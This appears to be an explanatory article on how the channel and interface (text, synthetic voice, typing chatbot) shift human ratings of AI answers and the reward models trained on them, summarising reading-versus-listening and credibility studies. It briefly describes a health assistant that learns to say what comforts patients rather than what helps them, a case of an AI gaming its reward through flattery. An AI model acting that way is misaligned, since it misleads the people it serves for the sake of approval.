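# How the interface and channel change human ratings of AI outputs

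## What does a human rating of an AI answer measure?

Companies that build AI language models ask people to judge the answers those models give. The judgement may be a score, a choice between two answers, or a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers use these judgements to rank models and to train new ones to give answers that people like. A rater is anyone who gives such a judgement, whether a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user.

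An AI's answer reaches the rater through a channel, such as text on a screen, a synthetic voice, a designed page or a talking avatar. The interface is everything the rater sees and uses besides the words, such as the layout, the speed at which text appears, and the buttons and scales for replying. A channel effect is a difference in judgement caused by presenting the same words through a different channel. How much these effects matter depends on what people think a rating measures, which is less settled than the heavy use of ratings suggests.

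### How people give ratings

The simplest method is to score one answer at a time. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a typical five-point scale, from "incorrect or unhelpful" to "correct, clear, and notably helpful". PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, used a finer scale, a slider from 1 to 100. The slider hid its number so that raters would not anchor on round figures (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, *Same Words, Different Judgments*, 2026).

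For training, developers mostly prefer comparisons. The rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, often with a degree (much better, slightly better, a tie). The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, which ruled out ties because a scale with an even number of points has no midpoint. Developers commonly discard the degree and keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one.

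Ordinary users supply ratings too. Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and ask the user to choose one. An arena is a public site where a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes. The largest, Arena, reported in 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had gathered over 82 million votes. When it was called LMArena, it told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release.

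All of these methods depend on an interface, but the textbook has little guidance on designing one. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because the effect of subtle changes is "not well-studied". For example, he notes that people are now used to models that reason before replying, so users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though they want the answer sooner.

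### From votes to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a language model. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data (raters' choices between outputs, or their scores for them) and use it to train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. They use the reward model in place of raters because no team could ask people to judge every answer a training run produces.

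The link between votes and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor a strength. If answer A has strength a and answer B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 votes. The formula fits if A is three times as strong as B, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If B then beats a third answer, C, in 60 of 100 votes, B is 1.5 times as strong as C. That makes A 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as strong as C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C in 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, of votes, though nobody has compared the two. This is how an arena can rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair.

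Reward models use the same formula with scores in place of strengths, where a score is the natural logarithm of a strength. The probability that A wins then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If C's score is set to 0, B's score is 0.41 and A's is 1.50. In training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.29 if that probability was 75% and 1.39 if it was 25%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all pairs.

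As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because only the gaps between scores matter. The basic formula also has no term for how an answer reached the rater, so if the channel changes which answer wins, the scores treat that effect as a difference between the answers themselves. Arena's *FAQ* says the site can extend the formula with extra features, which it does to account for style.

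### Quality, trust and warmth

Studies of AI answers collect ratings of several different things and often report them under one heading. Quality is how good the answer is for its purpose. Trust is how much the rater would rely on the answer, and it is called credibility when the question is about a particular statement. Warmth is how friendly or kind the answer or its source seems.

People rate warmth and trust differently when a survey asks about both. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, participants gave an average of 5.22 out of 7 to statements that the answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic, but only 3.43 to statements that AI chatbots are reliable, dependable and trustworthy. Some of that gap comes from the wording, since the warmth items concern the answers a participant had just read and the trust items concern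 chatbots in general. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using three levels of competence and three of warmth. Going from the lowest to the highest level raised trust by 2.31 points for competence and 0.60 for warmth. Warmth therefore does affect trust, but a rating of one is not a measure of the other.

Even a rating of quality alone can measure different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so each can be consistent while judging something different. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports that preference ratings under-represent factual correctness and that crowdworkers flag fewer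 errors in text that sounds assertive. One remedy is to ask about each quality separately. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of accuracy indicators in chatbots, participants gave separate ratings for their overall impression, their trust and the response's accuracy, then learned whether the response was right and rated their impression again.

The question raters are asked can change how systems rank. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, played listeners recordings of six commercial speech systems and of human actors. Listeners picked the system over the actor in 19% of trials when asked which sounded more human, and in 36% when asked which they would rather talk to. The systems that did best also differed between the two questions.

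### The parts of a rating

A simple way to keep these influences apart is to treat a rating as a sum:

rating = quality + uniform shift + item-specific shift + rater's habit + noise

Quality is whatever the study set out to measure. The channel effect is split into two shifts. The uniform shift is the channel's average effect on ratings over a large set of answers, and the item-specific shift is how far its effect on one answer differs from that average. Habit is the rater's own scoring tendency, and noise is the variation left over.

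Suppose answer A is worth 70 on a 100-point scale and answer B is worth 64, and a pleasant voice adds 8 points to any answer it reads aloud. In the last row only, A also contains a long list that is easy to scan on a page but tiresome to hear, so it loses 10 points when read aloud.

| Situation | Rating of A | Rating of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read | 70 | 64 | A wins by 6 |
| Both heard | 78 | 72 | A wins by 6 |
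| A read, B heard | 70 | 72 | B wins by 2 |
| Both heard, A's list costs it 10 | 68 | 72 | B wins by 4 |

The uniform shift of 8 cancels when both answers come through the same channel, just as the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. But it distorts any comparison across channels. In the third row, the weaker answer wins only because it was delivered by voice. A developer who compares a voice assistant's average score with a text chatbot's introduces the same bias on a larger scale. Item-specific shifts are the greater danger for preference data because they can change the winner even when both answers come through the same channel, as in the last row.

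The cancellation works only if the scale has room above both ratings. If two answers are already rated 95 and 99, adding 8 points pushes both against the top, and the gap shrinks or disappears.

Both kinds of shift appear in real ratings. Broukhim and colleagues took pairs of answers to 100 prompts from PRISM and randomly assigned people to read them or hear the same words in a synthetic voice. On average, listeners scored the answers about 7 points higher than the original PRISM participants had, while the new readers came within half a point of the original scores. The listeners' increase looks like a uniform shift, which would leave the gap between the two answers in each pair unchanged. The average change in that gap was 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, but the change varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If those changes follow a bell curve,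 listeners would reverse the order of roughly a third of the pairs that readers separated by 6 points.

Habit is the best understood term, because examiners have dealt with it in essay marking for decades. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe two common forms, severity, where a rater marks everything down, and centrality, where a rater stays in the middle of the scale. Severity cancels when one person judges both answers, but not when different people judge different models. Centrality does not fit a plain sum, because it shrinks the gaps between good and bad answers instead of shifting all the scores.

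One study tested a correction for differences in rater severity, using 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries in data released by OpenAI. The method, borrowed from educational testing, estimates each rater's severity alongside the quality of each summary. It works only if the raters' assignments overlap enough to link them. In the raw averages, a summariser trained with human feedback ranked third among the AI summarisers. A statistical model without rater terms moved it up to second, and adding the rater terms changed the order more drastically. The true order is unknown, so the study can't confirm that the corrected ranking is right, but it shows that a ranking can depend on which raters scored which summaries.

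Averaging ratings reduces noise, but not an effect that all the raters share. If one rating has noise of 20 points, the mean of 100 independent ratings has about 2. If A's list lowers every listener's rating by 10 points, it also lowers the average of 100 listeners by 10 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about tired or distressed annotators whose judgement drifts in the same direction. They present the drift as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and have not yet shown that it occurs. The same arithmetic applies to any influence that raters share, including the channel when they all listen to the answers.

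Some of the noise in ratings may arise because raters have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had scored twice, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on separate occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, meaning that the rater had no opinion but had to give a number. They interpreted other reversals as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. These labels are interpretations, since the researchers assigned them largely by what each exchange contained. If they are right, the sum above is too simple, because the channel helps determine what stands out and, for some questions, there may be no fixed quality for it to shift.

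### How much of a rating is about the answer

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the usual summary of how much of the variation in ratings of AI answers comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or chance. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) defines it as the variance of interest, here the variance between answers, divided by the total variance. It normally ranges from 0 to 1.

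If true differences between answers contribute a variance of 100, raters' habits another 100 and noise 200, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 100 / 400, or 0.25. This version measures absolute agreement, so it counts a rater's harshness as error. A consistency version ignores constant differences between raters, so it leaves out the habit term and gives 100 / 300, or 0.33. Broukhim and colleagues report an absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater of 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, a difference that chance could explain. Both values are poor by the usual conventions. Averages over several raters are much more reliable.

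A high ICC does not rule out channel effects. When every rater listens, any item-specific shift they share looks like a real difference between answers, and only a comparison between channels can reveal it. The variance of these shifts is added to both the numerator and the denominator of the ICC. In the example, a shift variance of 50 would raise the ICC from 0.25 to 0.33, even though the ratings would be further from the quality they were meant to measure.

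### When a channel effect is a preference

A shift in ratings between interfaces is often not an error. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had people judge answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to 80 prompts, either as text or as speech. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for suitable length fell from 1.70 among readers to 1.44 among listeners, and scores for amount of information and ease of understanding fell by less. The complaint was nearly always that the answer was too long, which is fair because a listener cannot skim or look back at an earlier item in a list. Developers of voice assistants need to know this, and they could not have learned it from readers' ratings.

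The researchers therefore collected more than 20,000 comparisons from people who could only listen to the answers. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later used the same comparisons to train Japanese speech models, and tested written-style and spoken-style answers separately to see what each gained or lost.

Whether a statement is correct doesn't depend on whether it is read or heard, so if a confident voice makes it seem more accurate, the effect is a bias whatever the product. Cho and colleagues found no such effect, but their correctness scores were 1.97 and 1.99 out of 2, which left almost no room to detect one.

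Warmth and trust fall in between, and the verdict on them depends on how the rating will be used. A user who enjoys a warm voice has a real preference, and a company may reasonably serve it. But the same high rating is misleading if a developer takes it as evidence that the advice is sound. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a health assistant that learns to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

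In the invented example, the 10 points that A lost for its list reflect its quality if A is meant for a voice assistant, but they distort the ratings if the goal is to rank written answers. Developers of speech models often overlook this choice. They take text that readers have already judged, convert it to audio and, as Broukhim and colleagues observe, assume that what suited readers will suit listeners.

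## Do people choose the same answer when they hear it as when they read it?

People often choose a different answer when they listen than when they read. In the most direct test so far, Broukhim and colleagues had one group read pairs of AI answers and another group listen to them. The two groups favoured the same answer on 53 of 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected if each group had picked at random.

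Some of the disagreement between readers and listeners is noise, since two groups of readers would not fully agree with each other either. The result therefore doesn't show that readers' preferences are almost useless for predicting listeners' preferences. The study measured agreement between readers on only some of the prompts. Other parts of the same data give stronger evidence that listening changes which answer people choose.

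### How the experiment worked

The prompts came from PRISM, the public dataset of scored conversations. The researchers excluded conversations that had been steered towards controversial subjects, which left 3,113. From these they picked 100 exchanges at random, screening out anything offensive or distressing. Each exchange had two answers to the same prompt. To make sure that some pairs differed clearly in length, the researchers took 25 of the exchanges from the tenth of the pool with the largest length differences, which were at least 449 characters.

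Kokoro, an open-source speech program, read all 200 answers aloud in one clear, neutral female voice. The researchers listened to every recording and replaced those with glitches or mispronunciations.

The participants were 106 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. Half were randomly assigned to read the answers and half to listen to them. Twelve failed an attention check, in which one of the two answers was nonsense. That left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged about 20 pairs, so 8 to 10 people in each group scored each answer.

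Both groups saw the earlier part of the conversation as text. The two answers then appeared one after the other, in an order balanced across raters. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it. Everyone scored each answer on PRISM's 1-to-100 slider, then chose one answer or declared a tie, and could type a reason. Most text comparisons put the answers side by side, but showing them in sequence kept the two tasks alike.

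One remaining difference in the interface was that listeners had an extra slider for rating the sound quality of each answer. Listening took 136 seconds per pair, compared with 79 for reading, though the two groups rated their tasks as equally difficult.

### What 53% agreement means

The researchers averaged each group's roughly nine scores for each answer and counted the answer with the higher average as that group's winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner in 53 of 100 comparisons. A hundred coin tosses produce 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so the two groups may agree no more often than chance. The margin of error runs from about 43% to 63%, so there could also be a fair amount of real agreement.

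Agreement rose when the researchers counted only the prompts on which each group clearly preferred one answer, though this left fewer prompts. They concluded that text and audio ratings converge when preferences are strong. But noise would produce the same pattern, because a few stray scores can decide which of two nearly equal answers wins, whatever the channel.

A second analysis, which deals with noise better, compared two statistical models of the gap between the answers in each pair. The simpler model assumes that listening changes the gap by the same amount on every prompt. The other lets the change vary from prompt to prompt, and it fitted the data much better (p < .001). The 13-point spread mentioned earlier is this second model's estimate of how much the change varies across prompts, after allowing for the scatter in individual scores.

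Even so, a change in the gap does not necessarily change the winner. If listening halved every gap, the change would be large for lopsided pairs and small for close ones. The second model would then fit better, but every winner would stay the same.

### How often would two groups of readers agree?

The natural comparison for the 53% is how often two separate groups of readers agree. Broukhim and colleagues report something close to this in an appendix, but only for 30 of the 100 prompts. They split the readers at random into two halves, found each half's winning answers, and repeated this 400 times. On average, the two halves agreed on 54% of prompts, and two halves of the listeners agreed on 56%.

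So on these prompts, the two halves of the readers disagreed with each other almost as often as the full groups of readers and listeners did across all 100 prompts. The halves are noisier than the full groups because each has only four or five scores per answer. If the gaps between answers follow a bell curve, doubling the number of raters would raise agreement to about 58% among readers and 61% among listeners.

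The same appendix compares the winners chosen by whole groups on the 30 prompts. In a follow-up experiment, one group of listeners heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. Readers chose the same winner as this group on 60% of prompts, while the original listeners, who heard the same answers in the same voice, did so on 50%. These figures are not very reliable because many people in the follow-up group barely moved the slider, but they provide no evidence that agreement was worse between readers and listeners than between the two groups of listeners.

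The 30 prompts are a poor guide to the rest, though, because readers found the answers to them unusually hard to tell apart. The single-rater intraclass correlation for readers was 0.09 on these prompts, against 0.24 on all 100. Two full groups of readers would therefore probably agree more often across the whole set, and a rough calculation from the reliability of the average scores suggests a rate of 60% to 75%. If so, 53% is lower than noise alone would produce, but perhaps by only 10 or 20 points. The researchers have not published the actual rate for all 100 prompts.

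### Prompts where the winner changed

The results for individual prompts are better evidence that some reversals are real. The three prompts with the largest changes all had different winners in the two groups.

| Request | Readers' average scores | Listeners' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| An interesting fact about fish | A 82.2, B 47.8 | A 58.2, B 90.7 |
| A six-month professional wrestling story | A 72.9, B 44.9 | A 72.6, B 90.1 |
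| Something lighter to watch | A 66.4, B 68.4 | A 75.2, B 33.7 |

On the fish prompt, readers put answer A ahead by 34.4 points and listeners put B ahead by 32.5, a change of 66.9 points. The scatter in individual scores gives an idea of how much change to expect by accident. On 30 of the prompts, its variance was 470 for readers and 357 for listeners. With nine scores per answer, the standard deviation of the accidental change is

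√(2 × 470/9 + 2 × 357/9) ≈ 14 points

Among 100 prompts, the largest change due to chance would then be around 37 points. All three changes in the table are larger, and the fish prompt's is much larger.

The raters' typed reasons help explain the result. Answer A gave three detailed facts about fish and B gave one. A reader praised A for "interesting facts about fishes as requested", while a listener complained that it "went off course by providing 3 facts" when the user had asked for one. Both interpretations of the request are reasonable, and the difference looks like a real preference for shorter answers in speech.

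The wrestling prompt is more worrying. Answer B told the livelier story, but it crowned its champion after three months and then broke off, although the user had asked for six. Readers marked it down heavily, but listeners scored it 17.5 points above A, even though at least one noticed a problem with the recording. Listeners can't easily check a plot against the instructions during 72 seconds of narration, whereas readers can do it at a glance. Training on the listeners' votes would reward an answer that did not follow the user's instructions.

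In the film exchange, answer B contained a sensible recommendation followed by invented dialogue. Readers dismissed the dialogue as "extra junk" and scored the two answers almost equally. Listeners had to hear all of it, and they gave B less than half of A's score. It is fair to mark a voice assistant down for this, but the listeners' scores are weak evidence of which answer gives the better recommendation.

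Broukhim and colleagues hypothesize that readers are better able to judge answers that need checking, while listeners respond more to the experience of hearing an answer. The average change was 27 points for open-ended requests for information and 13 for factual questions, but there were only six open-ended requests, and the type of prompt did not significantly predict the size of the change. The difference in length between the two answers was a better predictor, but still a weak one.

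The winner changed between reading and listening on 10 of the 12 follow-up requests, which continue an earlier exchange, compared with 9 of the 25 factual questions. Noise can push the true reversal rate towards 50% but not beyond it, because two groups choosing at random would agree half the time. If the true rate were 50%, 12 prompts would produce 10 or more reversals only about once in 50 tries. This result is suggestive, but follow-up requests were the most extreme of several prompt types, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a fresh sample.

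One possible cause is that listeners had to read the earlier conversation and then switch to audio for the answers, while readers stayed with text throughout. In a follow-up experiment, listeners heard the earlier turns too.

### Listeners score higher but separate answers less

On average, readers scored answers 6.2 points lower than listeners did, with an uncertainty interval of 1.1 to 11.3 points. The extra slider may have contributed to this difference. Listeners who rated an answer's sound quality one standard deviation higher also rated the answer itself 7.8 points higher, so their opinions of the voice and the content were hard to separate.

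AI models showed the same tendency. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to score the written and spoken versions, and all three scored the spoken ones higher, by 7 to 14 points. A human liking for voices may therefore not fully explain the preference.

Individual listeners also scored the two answers closer together than readers did. When raters picked a winner, their scores for the two answers differed by an average of 41.7 points among readers and 27.9 among listeners. The medians were 34 and 20, so a few extreme raters did not create the difference. A developer who treats every gap below a fixed size as a tie would discard more of the listeners' preferences than the readers'.

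Listeners' gaps may be smaller partly because listeners gave higher scores and so had less room at the top of the scale. They might also have used a narrower range of the slider overall. The researchers tested for this on two sets of 30 prompts by dividing each gap by the spread of that rater's own scores. Listeners' gaps were still about a fifth smaller than readers' in both sets, so a narrower range does not fully explain the result.

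Readers rated the answers further apart than listeners did, but they did not agree more with one another about which answer was better. Their single-rater reliability was, if anything, slightly lower than the listeners'.

### Length, order and the reasons people gave

Longer answers scored higher in both channels, but the advantage was smaller in speech. An answer one standard deviation longer than average gained 4.9 points from readers and 3.5 from listeners. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the fixed pace of speech, which prevents listeners from skimming or judging an answer's length at a glance. The difference between channels is one of the study's weaker findings because it is only just statistically significant (p = .045).

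A spoken answer can be longer than people would like and still be the more useful of two. Listeners rewarded length here, while those in the study by Cho and colleagues complained that spoken answers were too long, but raters in the two studies answered different questions. Cho's raters judged whether the length was suitable and scored helpfulness separately, and helpfulness averaged 1.95 out of 2 in both channels.

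Raters also scored whichever answer came second about 2.6 points higher, and this recency effect was similar for readers and listeners. It seems to come from seeing or hearing the answers one at a time, which is avoidable with text but not with speech. Balancing the order stops the effect from favouring either answer on average, but raters who get the same pair in opposite orders still disagree more. Replaying the first answer after hearing the second might help, and listeners chose to do so in 23% of trials.

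Raters explained 658 of their choices in writing. Listeners were more likely to use the words "user" and "help", while readers more often wrote "detail", "response" and "give". Broukhim and colleagues infer that listeners considered whether an answer helped the person asking, and that readers paid more attention to depth. The fish prompt fits that account. But word counts are weak evidence of how people decide, especially when giving a reason was optional.

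### Would a better voice bring listeners closer to readers?

All of these results come from one voice, which might have been too flat to bring out the differences between answers. The researchers therefore tried three other voices on 30 of the prompts, with 15 to 17 new listeners for each. They also ran a second experiment on a partly different set of 30 prompts, all with earlier turns, in which listeners heard the conversation history instead of reading it. One group of 22 heard a single voice speak both sides, while a group of 23 heard one voice for the user and another for the AI.

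The table gives the average gap between the two answers when raters picked a winner, adjusted for differences between prompts and raters. The last column shows how much of the difference between readers and the original listeners each change removed.

| Condition | Average gap | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Different voices** | | |
| Readers | 39.0 | |
| Original voice | 27.9 | |
| Male voice from the same program | 26.5 | none |
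| Serena, a second female voice | 26.4 | none |
| Chatterbox, the most expressive voice | 34.7 | 61% |
| **Spoken history** | | |
| Readers | 32.8 | |
| Original listeners (history as text) | 18.7 | |
| History in one voice | 15.4 | none |
| History in two voices | 28.3 | 68% |

The Chatterbox voice removed most of the difference between listening and reading, and its speed could explain this as easily as its expressiveness. Its pitch varied 1.9 times as much as the original voice's, but the male voice, whose pitch varied 1.5 times as much as the original's, removed none of the difference. Chatterbox was also the fastest voice, at 200 words a minute, compared with 158 for the original and fewer for the other two. Faster speech makes it easier to remember the first answer while hearing the second.

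The spoken history has a similar problem. Hearing the conversation in two voices removed 68% of the difference, while hearing it in one voice removed none, which suggests that knowing who is speaking helps. However, 10 of the 22 people in the one-voice group gave nearly the same score to everything, compared with 2 of the 23 in the two-voice group. The researchers cannot tell whether the single voice bored people or the group happened to be inattentive.

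Neither improvement was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though the two-voice history came close (p = .053, versus p = .51 for Chatterbox compared with the original voice). Neither differed significantly from reading, either. Groups of about 20 people are too small to show whether these changes remove most of the difference between listening and reading or hardly any.

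Even a reliable result would not settle whether listeners and readers choose the same answer, because the table shows how far apart raters placed two answers but not which one they preferred. A livelier voice could lead listeners to rate the answers as far apart as readers do while still preferring a different one.

### How far the result reaches

The models in PRISM wrote their answers for people to read. Kokoro read all of the text aloud, including digressions and stray text that a reader could skip. Developers often build speech datasets this way, so the findings apply directly to that practice, but they may not apply to answers written to be heard. If some reversals happen because written prose is awkward to listen to, writing for listeners should make them rarer.

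The recordings lacked much of what a human voice conveys, such as hesitation and changes of mood, and the experiment had no background noise. Including these features could widen or narrow the difference between channels. The raters all lived in the United States, and nearly nine in ten were native English speakers. People listening in a second language might find it harder to follow speech at a fixed pace, and the study cannot show how they would choose. The researchers excluded offensive content and cases where a model refuses a request, so the results don't show whether people judge a refusal differently when they hear it.

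Few other experiments can fill these gaps, because they seldom ask people to choose between the same two answers in different channels. Cho and colleagues presented identical answers as text and speech, but raters scored them one at a time. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* also used fixed answers, which some participants read and others read while hearing them aloud. Participants rated each answer's accuracy and risk, and how likely they would be to check it elsewhere. Such designs can show whether an answer's score changes, but not whether people would choose it over another answer.

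Research on video addresses this question less directly. In *Future You* (2025), people talked to an AI simulation of their older selves by text, by voice or through an avatar. Their ratings of the interaction did not differ significantly between the three, but each group had only about 23 people. The AI also wrote personal replies to each person, so differences in wording could have hidden an effect of the channel.

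*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) compared videos made in different ways. Viewers rated the message's credibility at 6.18 on average for the baseline video and 5.64 when both the pictures and the narration were synthetic, a drop of about half a standard deviation. Results from one synthetic voice or face may therefore not hold for another, even within the same channel.

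## Do the same words seem more credible when spoken or typed out in a chat?

A voice can make the same words seem more credible, especially when some of them are wrong. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presented the same short texts to 1,222 people as an encyclopedia page, a chatbot typing its answer, or a voice assistant speaking. People believed the voice assistant more than the encyclopedia and were worse at telling its accurate answers from its inaccurate ones. The evidence on the typing chatbot is weaker. Other studies found a small effect of speech, no effect of the interface, or slightly more trust in text.

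### Why speech or conversation might raise belief

A listener usually hears a sentence once, at the speaker's pace, while a reader can go back and compare it with another sentence. If an answer gives one death toll at the start and a different one at the end, a reader is more likely than a listener to notice. On this account, speech makes faults harder to find, so it should raise belief mainly in answers that contain faults, even if the voice itself is not persuasive.

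Sonja Utz, a co-author of the encyclopedia study, argues that a human-like voice creates social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, and that people then assume what they hear is true, as they would in a conversation, without asking for sources. The philosopher Paul Grice described a similar expectation, that people in a conversation try to be truthful, which he called the maxim of quality. A chatbot that types its reply while the user watches might trigger the same expectation, even though the user is reading.

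Ease of processing, by contrast, should make the written version more credible. People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in, such as those in a large, high-contrast font, and text is usually easier to follow than speech, partly because people can reread it. But rereading could also lower belief in an answer by exposing a mistake.

Anderl and colleagues also expected that readers would think harder about the answers than listeners would, and that people would enjoy the chatbot and the voice assistant more than the encyclopedia.

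### One text in three formats

The researchers wrote short answers to six general-knowledge questions, including what appendicitis is, how many people died on the Titanic and what to do on meeting a wolf. They condensed the accurate version of each answer from Wikipedia and other reliable sources, then made a second version with two to four errors. Some errors were factual, and others were contradictions that a careful person could catch without knowing the subject. For example, the faulty wolf answer recommended making loud noises to avoid being noticed.

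Each participant received three accurate and three inaccurate answers, all in one format. The encyclopedia group read altered screenshots of Wikipedia. The chatbot group watched screen recordings of a user asking ChatGPT a question and ChatGPT typing the reply. The voice group watched videos of a user asking Amazon's Alexa a question and Alexa answering aloud. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was. They did not ask either system questions themselves.

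The first experiment tested 556 people in the United Kingdom in June 2023, and the second tested another 666 in October 2023. The second used four of the six questions and added versions without brand names. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They excluded participants who admitted looking up the facts, about 7% in each experiment and at similar rates across formats.

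### Telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones

More belief is not harmful in itself, because people can also be too sceptical. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods. Discernment, the difference between how credible people find accurate and inaccurate information, is a better measure of harm.

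Suppose readers rate an accurate answer 5.5 out of 7 and an inaccurate one 4.7. Their discernment, the difference between the two ratings, is 0.8. If listeners rate the same answers 5.7 and 5.3, both scores rise but discernment falls to 0.4. A uniform shift would have left discernment unchanged. It falls only when the channel raises the inaccurate answer's rating more than the accurate one's, which is a particularly unwelcome item-specific shift.

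Anderl and colleagues found this pattern for the voice assistant in both experiments. The typing chatbot's position was less stable.

| Difference in discernment | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice lower than encyclopedia | Yes (p < .001) | Yes (p = .008) |
| Voice lower than typing chatbot | Yes (p = .02) | Not significant (p = .665) |
| Typing chatbot lower than encyclopedia | Not significant (p = .212) | Yes (p = .029) |

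The researchers think reading helps people spot errors and conversation makes it harder. A typing chatbot involves both, so it should fall between the encyclopedia and the voice assistant. The table fits this explanation, but it would also fit a typing effect close to zero. The evidence for a typing effect comes mainly from the second experiment, where the researchers had predicted it.

Partial eta squared, the measure of effect size in these experiments, is the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The format's effect on overall credibility was 0.11 in the first experiment and only 0.03 in the second. Its effect on discernment was small in both, at 0.03 and 0.02.

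The change in questions may explain part of the drop. The researchers removed the wolf question because people found it less credible than the others. They also removed a question about the number of bones in the body, on which the chatbot and voice groups had rated the inaccurate answer slightly above the accurate one. Removing that question could make these groups look better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

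Brand names did not change average credibility (p = .973) or the effects of format on credibility and discernment, so the reputations of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia can't explain the results. However, the unbranded versions still looked or sounded like an encyclopedia, a chatbot or a voice assistant, so participants knew what kind of source they were judging. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of watching text appear from the effect of knowing that it came from a chatbot.

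Participants also rated how trustworthy they found each kind of source in general, and they rated encyclopedias highest. Their ratings of actual answers showed the opposite pattern. A company would therefore learn little about which product users believe when it is wrong by asking them which one they trust.

### Which explanations held up

After the last answer, participants rated how easy the information was to understand, how strongly they felt the presence of an intelligent being, how much they enjoyed the task and how much mental effort they put in. Each cell below gives the average from the first experiment, then the second.

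| Rating | Encyclopedia | Typing chatbot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of processing (1–7) | 5.97, 5.90 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.61, 5.45 |
| Social presence (1–7) | 2.49, 2.56 | 3.72, 3.53 | 3.41, 3.26 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.24, 4.53 | 4.96, 4.99 | 4.60, 4.32 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 85.9, 72.8 | 85.1, 75.2 | 86.9, 77.5 |

As predicted, both conversational systems scored about a point higher than the encyclopedia on social presence. The chatbot scored at least as high as the voice assistant, so a system does not need a voice to create social presence. People also found speech the hardest to process, as predicted.

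The other two predictions failed. Mental effort did not differ significantly between formats, so there is no sign that readers thought harder. The voice assistant was expected to be fun but had the lowest average enjoyment in both experiments. Participants may have found it dull to watch Alexa answer a stranger's question about appendicitis, and the researchers suggest that this passive task contributed to the result.

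The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether format seems to affect belief through something else, such as social presence. People who reported more ease, social presence or enjoyment also rated the answers as more credible. Compared with the encyclopedia, the conversational systems gained credibility through social presence but lost some because they were harder to follow and, in the first experiment, because people enjoyed them less. These influences seem to have roughly cancelled out, because the effect of format was about as large after allowing for all of them.

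Participants rated the voice assistant more credible than the chatbot in the first experiment and equally credible in the second. They did so even though the chatbot was easier to follow and more enjoyable, which should have made it more credible. When the analysis controlled for ease and enjoyment, the voice assistant's advantage grew, and in the second experiment it became statistically significant.

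Something else about the voice must therefore make the words more credible. The obvious explanation is that speech is harder to go back over, but the experiments did not test this directly. Participants rated their overall effort, which is a poor measure of whether they had compared two sentences. The mediation analysis also covered average credibility rather than discernment, so it does not show why errors were harder to spot by ear.

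Even the link with social presence may not be causal, because finding an answer convincing may lead someone to feel that an intelligent being produced it. Anderl and colleagues recommend changing the proposed causes one at a time, for example by making the text harder to read or the voice more mechanical. Researchers could test the effect of rereading directly by making each written sentence disappear after a few seconds, or by letting listeners replay the recording.

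### Adding a voice to text

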